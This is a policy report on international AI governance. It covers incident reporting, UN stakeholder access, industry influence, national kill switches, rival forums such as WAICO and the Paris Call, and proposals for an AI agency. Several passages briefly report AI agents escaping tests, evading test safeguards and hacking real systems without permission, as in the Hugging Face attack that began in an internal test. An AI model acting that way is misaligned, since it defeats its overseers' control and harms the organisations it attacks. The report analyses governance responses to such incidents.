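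The Forum argues that reporting of near misses should be voluntary, because broad duties would give officials too many reports to handle and make companies less candid. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara, recommends mandatory reports of near misses, including those during training and internal use, with a trial of legal protection for companies that report early. The Forum is right about the danger of too many reports, though its members would also benefit from lighter duties. After the events of July, Kara has the better case for serious near misses, such as an agent escaping from a test, but reporting of minor ones could stay voluntary.

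### Who may take part in UN meetings

Companies and civil society groups could attend the July Dialogue, send written submissions and speak in some sessions. The obstacles they faced were mostly practical. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups have asked for help with visas, for a way to contribute when they cannot get a turn to speak, and for the organisers to consult more people at the Internet Governance Forum, a separate UN meeting. Access may matter more in 2027, because governments will agree on the common understandings among themselves.

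Outside organisations need accreditation to attend the Global Mechanism's plenary meetings, and a single state can block an applicant. The objecting state does not have to give a reason, and the chair can only try to change its position in consultations of up to three months, according to UNODA. Accredited groups may speak after governments if time allows.

States blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied in 2026, and Russia alone objected to 43, according to Hakmeh and Kaspar's *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (2026). Hakmeh and Kaspar both work with organisations that states blocked. The EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026) counts 43 objections among 70 applicants, perhaps because it leaves out some applicants. By either count, states excluded more than half, including universities, think tanks, security companies and the EU's own Institute for Security Studies.

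Fourteen organisations asked to speak at the stakeholder session in July, for four minutes each. One was FIRST, an association whose 874 incident response teams in 118 countries exchange warnings about attacks every day. Another was the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, whose speaker favoured legally binding agreements, as Russia does.

Hakmeh and Kaspar point out that exclusion hurts poorer states most, because rich governments can consult their own companies at home. But Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026) notes that states cannot use these objections to keep experts out of the thematic groups. Governments can also put outside experts in their own delegations. The thematic groups are therefore the best place for AI companies and incident responders to help, even though governments approve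 the final texts elsewhere.

### Should companies help write their own rules?

The main objection to involving companies is that they will weaken the rules, and California offers some evidence of this. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers removed safety and liability provisions from SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. A year later, state officials concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener called the choice of a narrower law a mistake. The vetoed bill, which OpenAI had opposed, would have required developers to report some incidents in which a model acted without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt.

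OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. This suggests that companies do not always want weak rules, though large developers can also afford strict ones more easily than smaller rivals can. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If governments have no standards of their own by then, they may adopt the companies' standards.

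Excluding companies from negotiations on AI rules would limit their influence, but it would work badly because regulators need information that only developers have. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty takes this approach. Its parties must protect their health policies from the tobacco industry, and they exclude it from their meetings, though tobacco companies still lobby national governments.

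A better approach is to let companies give evidence but not draw the conclusions. American air accident investigators accept engineers and data from manufacturers but analyse the evidence and write the findings themselves. This separation was missing when the US regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people, before Congress tightened the system in 2020.

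The EU tried something similar for its Code of Practice. Independent experts led the drafting, and companies commented alongside academics and civil society. Critics complained that the developers had better access than other groups. But the companies did not get everything they wanted. The final text includes reporting deadlines and outside evaluation, and Meta refused to sign it.

Kara recommends mandatory independent investigations of the most serious incidents, along with rules on which data developers must keep. The investigations of the Hugging Face attack were voluntary and limited in scope, and they produced useful lessons but left important questions open. Investigators also need independent funding. The Forum has allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations, which is welcome, but researchers may hesitate to criticise companies that pay for their next project.

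### What would Mottley's cut-off take?

Small states have the least influence over these rules, so Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, wants a "kill switch" that does not depend on the rules. At the Bridgetown summit, she also agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, allAfrica reported.

In its contracts, the government could reserve the right to suspend a service at any time without a penalty. The supplier would have to confirm the shutdown within, say, an hour, name a contact who can be reached at night, and return the government's data. These terms would cover only what the state buys, but the central bank could require private banks to include similar clauses in their contracts as a condition of their licences. EU law already requires banks to plan how they would leave a critical technology supplier. Barbados could agree a standard clause with its Caribbean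 neighbours.

Officials need legal authority to cut off services that the state did not buy. The law should say what counts as an emergency, who decides and when the order expires, and should allow a court to review the order. Without these limits, a government could use the power to silence a chatbot that criticised it. American lawmakers proposed a similar power for the US government after the July attack, according to Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The American power would be stronger than a Barbadian one because the US government could order a developer to stop a model at its source.

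Compensation is harder to secure. A Barbadian court could order an American developer to pay, but the bank might struggle to collect if the developer had no assets on the island. Barbados could ask developers that sell there to carry insurance or deposit money in advance, but some might then stop selling there.

A government can cut off its own use of foreign AI models fairly easily. Ministries can send all their requests to AI models through one gateway, which officials can close without the supplier's help. A national block is less reliable. People can get around it with a virtual private network, and many AI services share cloud servers with unrelated businesses, so a crude block might also disable a payment system. Other software may contain a foreign model without the buyer knowing, and a downloaded model keeps working even if the connection is cut.

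The government would also need a fallback. If a hospital relies on AI to sort urgent cases, switching the AI off could harm patients unless staff can sort cases without it. Ministries should keep a list of the services that depend on each model and practise a shutdown once a year.

None of this would stop an agent attacking from abroad; the developer or its cloud provider would have to do that. Governments could add to Guterres's proposed framework a requirement that developers answer verified emergency requests from any state within a few hours. The UN's contact directory could help a developer check that a request really came from Barbados.

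## Should the UN be the centre of AI governance?

Nearly every government belongs to the UN, which makes it a good place to agree on shared terms, pass on warnings and help countries that have few specialists. It is poorly suited to testing frontier models or restraining the companies that build them, because it lacks the staff and the powers, and because the United States, home to most of those companies, rejects global AI governance altogether. Other groups of states can move faster, but they also leave out some important participants.

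### Three theories of how to organise it

In 2020 Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on older regimes for trade, the environment and security to examine whether one international body or many should govern AI. A central body has more political weight, and it saves effort for small states, which can send their one specialist to a single meeting. But it tends to be slow. In 1947, 23 countries agreed on a first round of tariff cuts in about seven months, while the Uruguay Round of trade talks, with 123 countries, ran from 1986 to 1994. A central body is also brittle, because nothing else is ready to take over if it fails or an industry captures it.

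Cihon and his colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could work better than a fragmented system, but that a bad one would be worse because governments would find it so hard to replace. They also describe a trade-off between breadth and depth: a body that tries to include every country usually has to ask little of each. For AI, this implies either a universal body with weak rules or a small one with strong rules. The talks on autonomous weapons fit this pattern well, since delegates gave up the word "negotiate" to keep Russia and the United States on board.

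Robert Keohane and David Victor studied climate change in 2011 and found a loose set of overlapping institutions with nobody in charge, which they called a regime complex, rather than a single regime. They expect one to form when powerful states want different things and nobody is sure what a commitment will cost, which describes AI well. In their view, a regime complex can be an advantage because willing countries can go ahead without the rest and change course as they learn, but it can also leave gaps and contradictions. They proposed judging such a system by its coherence, accountability, clarity, durability, quality of information and fairness. AI governance would probably do worst on coherence, since each law defines an incident differently, and on fairness, since many countries had no part in the early initiatives.

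Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal describe how an international organisation that cannot command companies or states can enlist willing partners to influence them on its behalf, which they call orchestration. The organisation offers these partners information, money, public approval or a place to meet. The UN Environment Programme, for example, helped to build up the Global Reporting Initiative, whose standards thousands of companies now use to report on their environmental effects, although no treaty obliges them to.

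Orchestration needs capable partners, and it works best when they accept the orchestrating organisation as the natural leader in its field. The theory therefore predicts that the UN will be useful on AI as long as national safety institutes, standards bodies and regional organisations want to work with it, and that a serious rival would weaken it. Guterres's proposed risk framework relies on this approach, because national institutes would do most of the testing. Those institutes have their own ten-member network, which is outside the UN and does not include China.

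### The United States

American officials have consistently opposed global governance of AI. At the Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He told an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

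Kratsios returned to the Council in September 2026, when Altman and Amodei asked it for safeguards. He replied that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", according to Borenstein and Peltz's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026). He also said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

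The United States has a clear commercial interest behind this objection, because American companies would bear most of the cost of any global rule. But it still takes part in talks. Two days after that Council meeting, it agreed to set up an incident channel with China, and in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions on the Paris Call without signing it. The United States mainly objects to a standing authority over its companies, which leaves some room for shared definitions and voluntary notices.

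The United States has also been leaving UN bodies. It left the World Health Organization in January 2026, and in the same month President Trump ordered officials to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN entities. For the UN entities, this means an end to American participation and funding as far as the law allows. Several of them work on AI, including the UN University, which employs the staff who help the Panel with drafting, and the regional commissions that held consultations for the July Dialogue. The American withdrawal from UNESCO takes effect on 31 December 2026. The ITU was not among the 66 organisations, probably because its technical standards matter to American companies.

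### China and its new organisation

China presents itself as a supporter of the UN. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council in September 2025 that the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). A year later, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

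This support requires few concessions from China at present. Developing countries, many of which are close to Beijing, hold a majority in the General Assembly, and the main alternative forums are Western. In UN cyber talks, China has insisted on consensus, which lets it block proposals it opposes. A proposal to let outsiders examine Chinese models would test its support more seriously.

China is also building an institution of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. WAICO is to be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. After signing, governments normally still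 have to ratify the agreement, choose a head and pay for staff.

The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. These aims are broad enough to cover almost anything the UN does on AI. According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), China's foreign ministry has emphasised narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries. WAICO will therefore most likely start with training and infrastructure.

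Guterres attended the signing, ten days after opening the Dialogue in Geneva. He may have hoped to keep WAICO close to the UN, and a well-funded partner for capacity-building would be welcome. But WAICO could also become a rival and make orchestration harder. If Chinese money for AI goes to WAICO in Shanghai, less may go to the UN's proposed fund, and the UN would have to coordinate with an organisation that the United States is very unlikely to join.

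### Russia, France and the European Union

Russia wants the UN to be only a meeting place for governments. Its deputy representative told the Security Council in September 2026 that each state should decide for itself how humans control AI, and that any dialogue must be intergovernmental and based on consensus (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Russia had already warned the Council in December 2024 against imposing Western-led rules (United Nations, *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*). Russia and the United States therefore end up with similar positions, since neither accepts an international body that can tell it what to do.

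Of the Security Council's permanent members, France asks the UN to do the most. Shang and Tan report that France called the September meeting while it held the Council's presidency, and that its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global governance mechanism. Seven weeks later President Macron launched the Paris Call outside the UN. The two approaches can fit together, because France can take a text agreed by a small group to a larger one.

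The EU supports the UN's AI bodies but does not depend on them, since it has its own law and regulator. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, made the EU's clearest recent request by signing Norway and Finland's call for UN members to explore a new international institution. The United Kingdom prefers to work through the G20. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global standards.

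### Developing countries do not want one thing

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, the Center on International Cooperation notes. Many speakers from developing countries wanted a larger part in writing the rules, but they disagreed about what the rules should do. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, collected their statements:

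| Country | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI |
| Barbados | Rules that every state has had a chance to shape |
| South Africa | An African stake in the rules, linked to the continent's critical minerals |
| DR Congo | Support for the Dialogue and a capacity-building fund |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, training and affordable access |
| Pakistan | Openness to slowing frontier AI, provided this does not become "a new form of gatekeeping" |
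| India | Each nation's right to develop its own models and strategy |
| Nigeria | Refusal to give up its technological future "to paranoia" |
| Argentina | No regulation in advance, and limited liability for companies that use AI agents |

The UN is the obvious venue for Barbados, which has little influence anywhere else. India has enough engineers and customers to bargain alone and can build alliances through its own AI diplomacy. A UN text that satisfied both Türkiye and Argentina could contain very little. The most common request was for access to the technology, so a UN process that offered only safety rules would probably lose the support of many governments that now defend it.

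### The G7, the OECD and the AI summits

The G7 began its Hiroshima process in May 2023 and agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. The OECD then built a reporting system in which companies publish answers to the same questions about how they manage risk. Twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took part in the first round in 2025. The OECD also wrote the definition of an AI system that European lawmakers adapted for the AI Act. Its skilled staff do patient technical work. But China and most developing countries are not OECD members, and a company that stops reporting faces no penalty.

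The AI summits started at Bletchley Park in November 2023 with a focus on safety, and both the United States and China signed the first declaration. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. By the Paris summit of February 2025, the emphasis had moved from safety to adoption, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries, including China, signed the declaration there, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

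Each host of an AI summit can change the topic, which keeps the summits flexible but makes follow-up unreliable. No permanent secretariat checks whether earlier promises were kept. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, seven weeks after the second UN Dialogue in New York. Small delegations will find it hard to prepare for both.

### The call by Norway and Finland

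Norway and Finland launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. Leaders representing 20 states and the European Commission signed it that day, and by 20 November the signatories had grown to 32 states and the Commission. The first group included Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates as well as Germany and Canada, so the initiative is far from purely Western.

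*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory tests before release and give independent evaluators enough access. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

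The last idea, a threshold for calling meetings, is the most original. Governments now usually meet after an incident or on a fixed date. A threshold would trigger a meeting because of what a model can do, for example when tests show that it can carry out a complex cyber attack without help. Someone would still have to run the tests and report the results to the other states, and the most important results would come from developers in two countries that were not among the first signatories.

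Kazakhstan signed both this call and the WAICO agreement. Other governments may do the same, since neither text prevents it and joining several groups is an easy way to keep options open. Keohane and Victor's theory would predict this behaviour.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security dates from 9 November 2026, and counts of its signatories differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signing that day. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies. Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone appear only on the Dutch list, and the Japanese developer Sakana AI only on Stanciuc's. UN News, in a story that Global Issues republished, reported 17 states and ten developers by 20 November. The counts probably differ because some signatures arrived late.

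The text's main appeal is that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it alongside governments, which has not happened with any UN document on AI. The companies committed to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which matters because the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test. All sides also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in a shared public repository, and to work on rapid alerts. Governments promised whistleblowers a secure channel.

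Qualifications weaken the call. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text leaves them room to decide when that is. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call was too weak. The call sets no common limit on risk, and Google and Meta did not join it. The promise to publish comparable test results is the easiest to check, because readers can see in a year's time whether the repository exists.

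### How the UN compares

The figures below are for the dates given, and "enforcement" means the power to penalise a company or a state.

| | Membership | Speed | Expertise | Enforcement | Washington and Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel and Dialogue | All 193 UN members can attend the Dialogue | 21 months from the Global Digital Compact to the Panel's first report | 40 scientists and other experts, with no power to test models | None | Both are UN members, but the United States opposes the Panel |
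| G7 and OECD | 7 and 38 states | Five months for the Hiroshima code | Strong on policy and data | None | United States only |
| AI summits | Varies; 58 countries signed in Paris in 2025 | One declaration per summit | Links to the International AI Safety Report | None | Both signed in 2023 |
| Norway–Finland call | 32 states and the European Commission (20 November 2026) | 12 more states in two months | Depends on national institutes | None | Neither at the launch |
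| Paris Call | 17 states and ten developers (20 November 2026) | One meeting for the declaration | Several frontier developers | None | Neither |
| WAICO | 29 signatories (July 2026) | One year from proposal to signature | Not yet clear | None announced | China only |

The UN's clear advantage is its broad membership, which matters a great deal for some tasks and very little for others. A warning about a stolen model should reach every country where a thief might use it, so a warning system that left out 150 states would have a serious fault. Developing a method to detect whether a model deceives its testers needs perhaps 50 very good researchers, and most governments have none to send.

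Comparisons with its rivals make the UN look slower than it is, because a declaration creates no institution and leaders can sign one in an afternoon. The UN took 21 months to set up a panel, choose its members by an open process and publish a report, which is respectable for a new body. It could also act sooner than its calendar suggests. According to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the former Kenyan negotiator Tony Oweke points out that the formal review of the Panel and the Dialogue must wait until 2027 or 2028, but any member can propose an Assembly resolution at any time.

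AI companies are partly responsible for the UN's shortage of expertise. Oweke complains that they have urged governments to act together on safety but have not taken part meaningfully in UN discussions of AI. Their leaders did go to the Security Council two days after Stokel-Walker's article appeared. The ITU has also started an AI for Good Global Commission, whose more than 40 founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. A commission of executives can give the UN information, but it cannot replace independent testers.

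Critics are right to call the UN toothless, but no alternative, including the Paris Call and the G7, does better on enforcement. Penalties come from national regulators, courts and the EU, whichever forum writes the text. The Security Council could in theory go further than any of them, but the American and Chinese vetoes make that unlikely.

The hardest test for the UN is bringing in both the United States and China, and it has done so only formally, in that both attend its meetings and have a veto in the Security Council. They remain divided, as Reuters put it in September, over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left mainly to the market. They have agreed to exchange specific information about dangerous AI only through their bilateral incident channel. Oweke thinks any UN role beyond blunt discussion depends on persuading the American government, which he calls "an extremely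 uphill task".

Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, sensibly suggests that the UN should do what only it can and leave the rest to national governments, regions or industry. Her example of an international task is monitoring AI incidents, which cross borders and which few countries can track alone.

This would suit the new coalitions too. The states behind the Paris Call could write a common incident form with the developers, try it for a few months, and offer it to the consultations before the May 2027 Dialogue. Developing countries would reasonably object if they received a finished text, so a few of them should help write the first draft. Kenya, which belongs to the network of testing institutes and signed the Norway–Finland call, and Sierra Leone, which signed the Paris Call, would be suitable candidates.

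### Less money and a new Secretary-General

The UN is taking on AI while its budget and staff shrink. In December 2025 the General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7% less than for 2025, and cut thousands of posts. Members owed a record $1.57 billion in dues at the end of 2025, and in January 2026 Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse". The United States, which should pay 22% of the regular budget, owed most of this. *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026) describes an organisation that major powers increasingly bypass.

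The $3 billion that Guterres wants for the AI fund is nearly as much as the UN's annual regular budget. A central testing body would be much cheaper. Britain's AI safety institute started with the equivalent of roughly 4% of that budget. But even 4% is difficult to find when managers are cutting posts, and the Panel already relies on voluntary donors. If the UN becomes the centre of any AI work in the next few years, that work will have to be inexpensive, such as maintaining a register of contacts or a shared vocabulary.

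A shortage of money helps in one way, by giving governments a reason to merge overlapping programmes, but it also makes the UN more dependent on whoever offers to pay.

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. The Panel and the Dialogue are based on an Assembly resolution, so they will outlast him, but the risk framework and the fund are still largely his own proposals, and his successor could quietly drop them. In his last address to the Assembly, he asked the leading AI countries to share information on new risks and cooperate on testing, Slodkowski reports.

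The process for selecting a Secretary-General probably favours cautious candidates. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate, so both Washington and Beijing have to find the winner acceptable. Someone who had campaigned for strong international control of AI would have struggled to be selected. A less outspoken Secretary-General might even make more progress with the United States, by asking for a common form for reporting incidents before asking for oversight.

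### Does AI need its own UN agency?

The UN's advisory body considered an AI agency. In its interim report of December 2023, it listed seven functions that international institutions could perform, from assessing where AI is heading to holding actors to binding norms, and expected the later ones to be harder to achieve. In its final report in 2024, it recommended the earlier functions but not an agency. It wrote that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

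Supporters of an agency can argue that this condition now holds. Norway and Finland cite AI systems that have evaded test safeguards and gained access to real systems without permission, and call for an institution that can enable verification. Their call in effect answers the advisory body, two years later. Erdoğan's proposal for a UN convention could provide the legal basis for such an agency.

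The usual model is the IAEA, whose staff inspect nuclear sites. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested a similar body for the most powerful AI. The comparison has some merit, because training a frontier model takes a large data centre full of specialised chips, and inspectors can count chips and measure the electricity they use. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell what the chips are computing. Any limit based on hardware would also need frequent revision as methods improve. Once somebody has copied a finished model, inspectors cannot be sure of finding every copy.

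A political difference is probably more important. The IAEA's inspections mainly check that countries without nuclear weapons do not build them. The five recognised nuclear powers, which accept only voluntary inspections of sites they choose, had a strong interest in a system that constrained everyone else. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China first, since they have the most advanced models, and they would gain the least from it. Even the IAEA took time. It opened in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs, and most of its inspections rest on a treaty that took effect in 1970.

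Civil aviation is a more modest model. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and since 1999 has audited how well national authorities apply them. It does not inspect every airline and cannot ground one. But the United States refuses new flights by airlines from countries whose regulators fall short of the standards, which gives those countries a strong reason to comply. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI in 2023, in which an international organisation would certify countries that regulate AI properly and its members would restrict trade in AI and chips with the rest.

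This design needs fewer international inspectors and leaves company secrets with national regulators, but its sanctions work best against small countries. If the United States declined to be certified, members would have to block American models that their hospitals, banks and ministries use every day, and hardly any government would do so. The system could start only if American companies gained something from it, such as foreign governments accepting their test results without repeating the tests.

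Governments could test the audits before deciding whether to create an agency. The 32 states behind the Norway–Finland call could have experts review one another's AI regulators, starting with a few volunteers, and publish the findings. If Norwegian and Kenyan officials cannot agree on what makes a regulator competent, the 193 members of an agency will not agree either.
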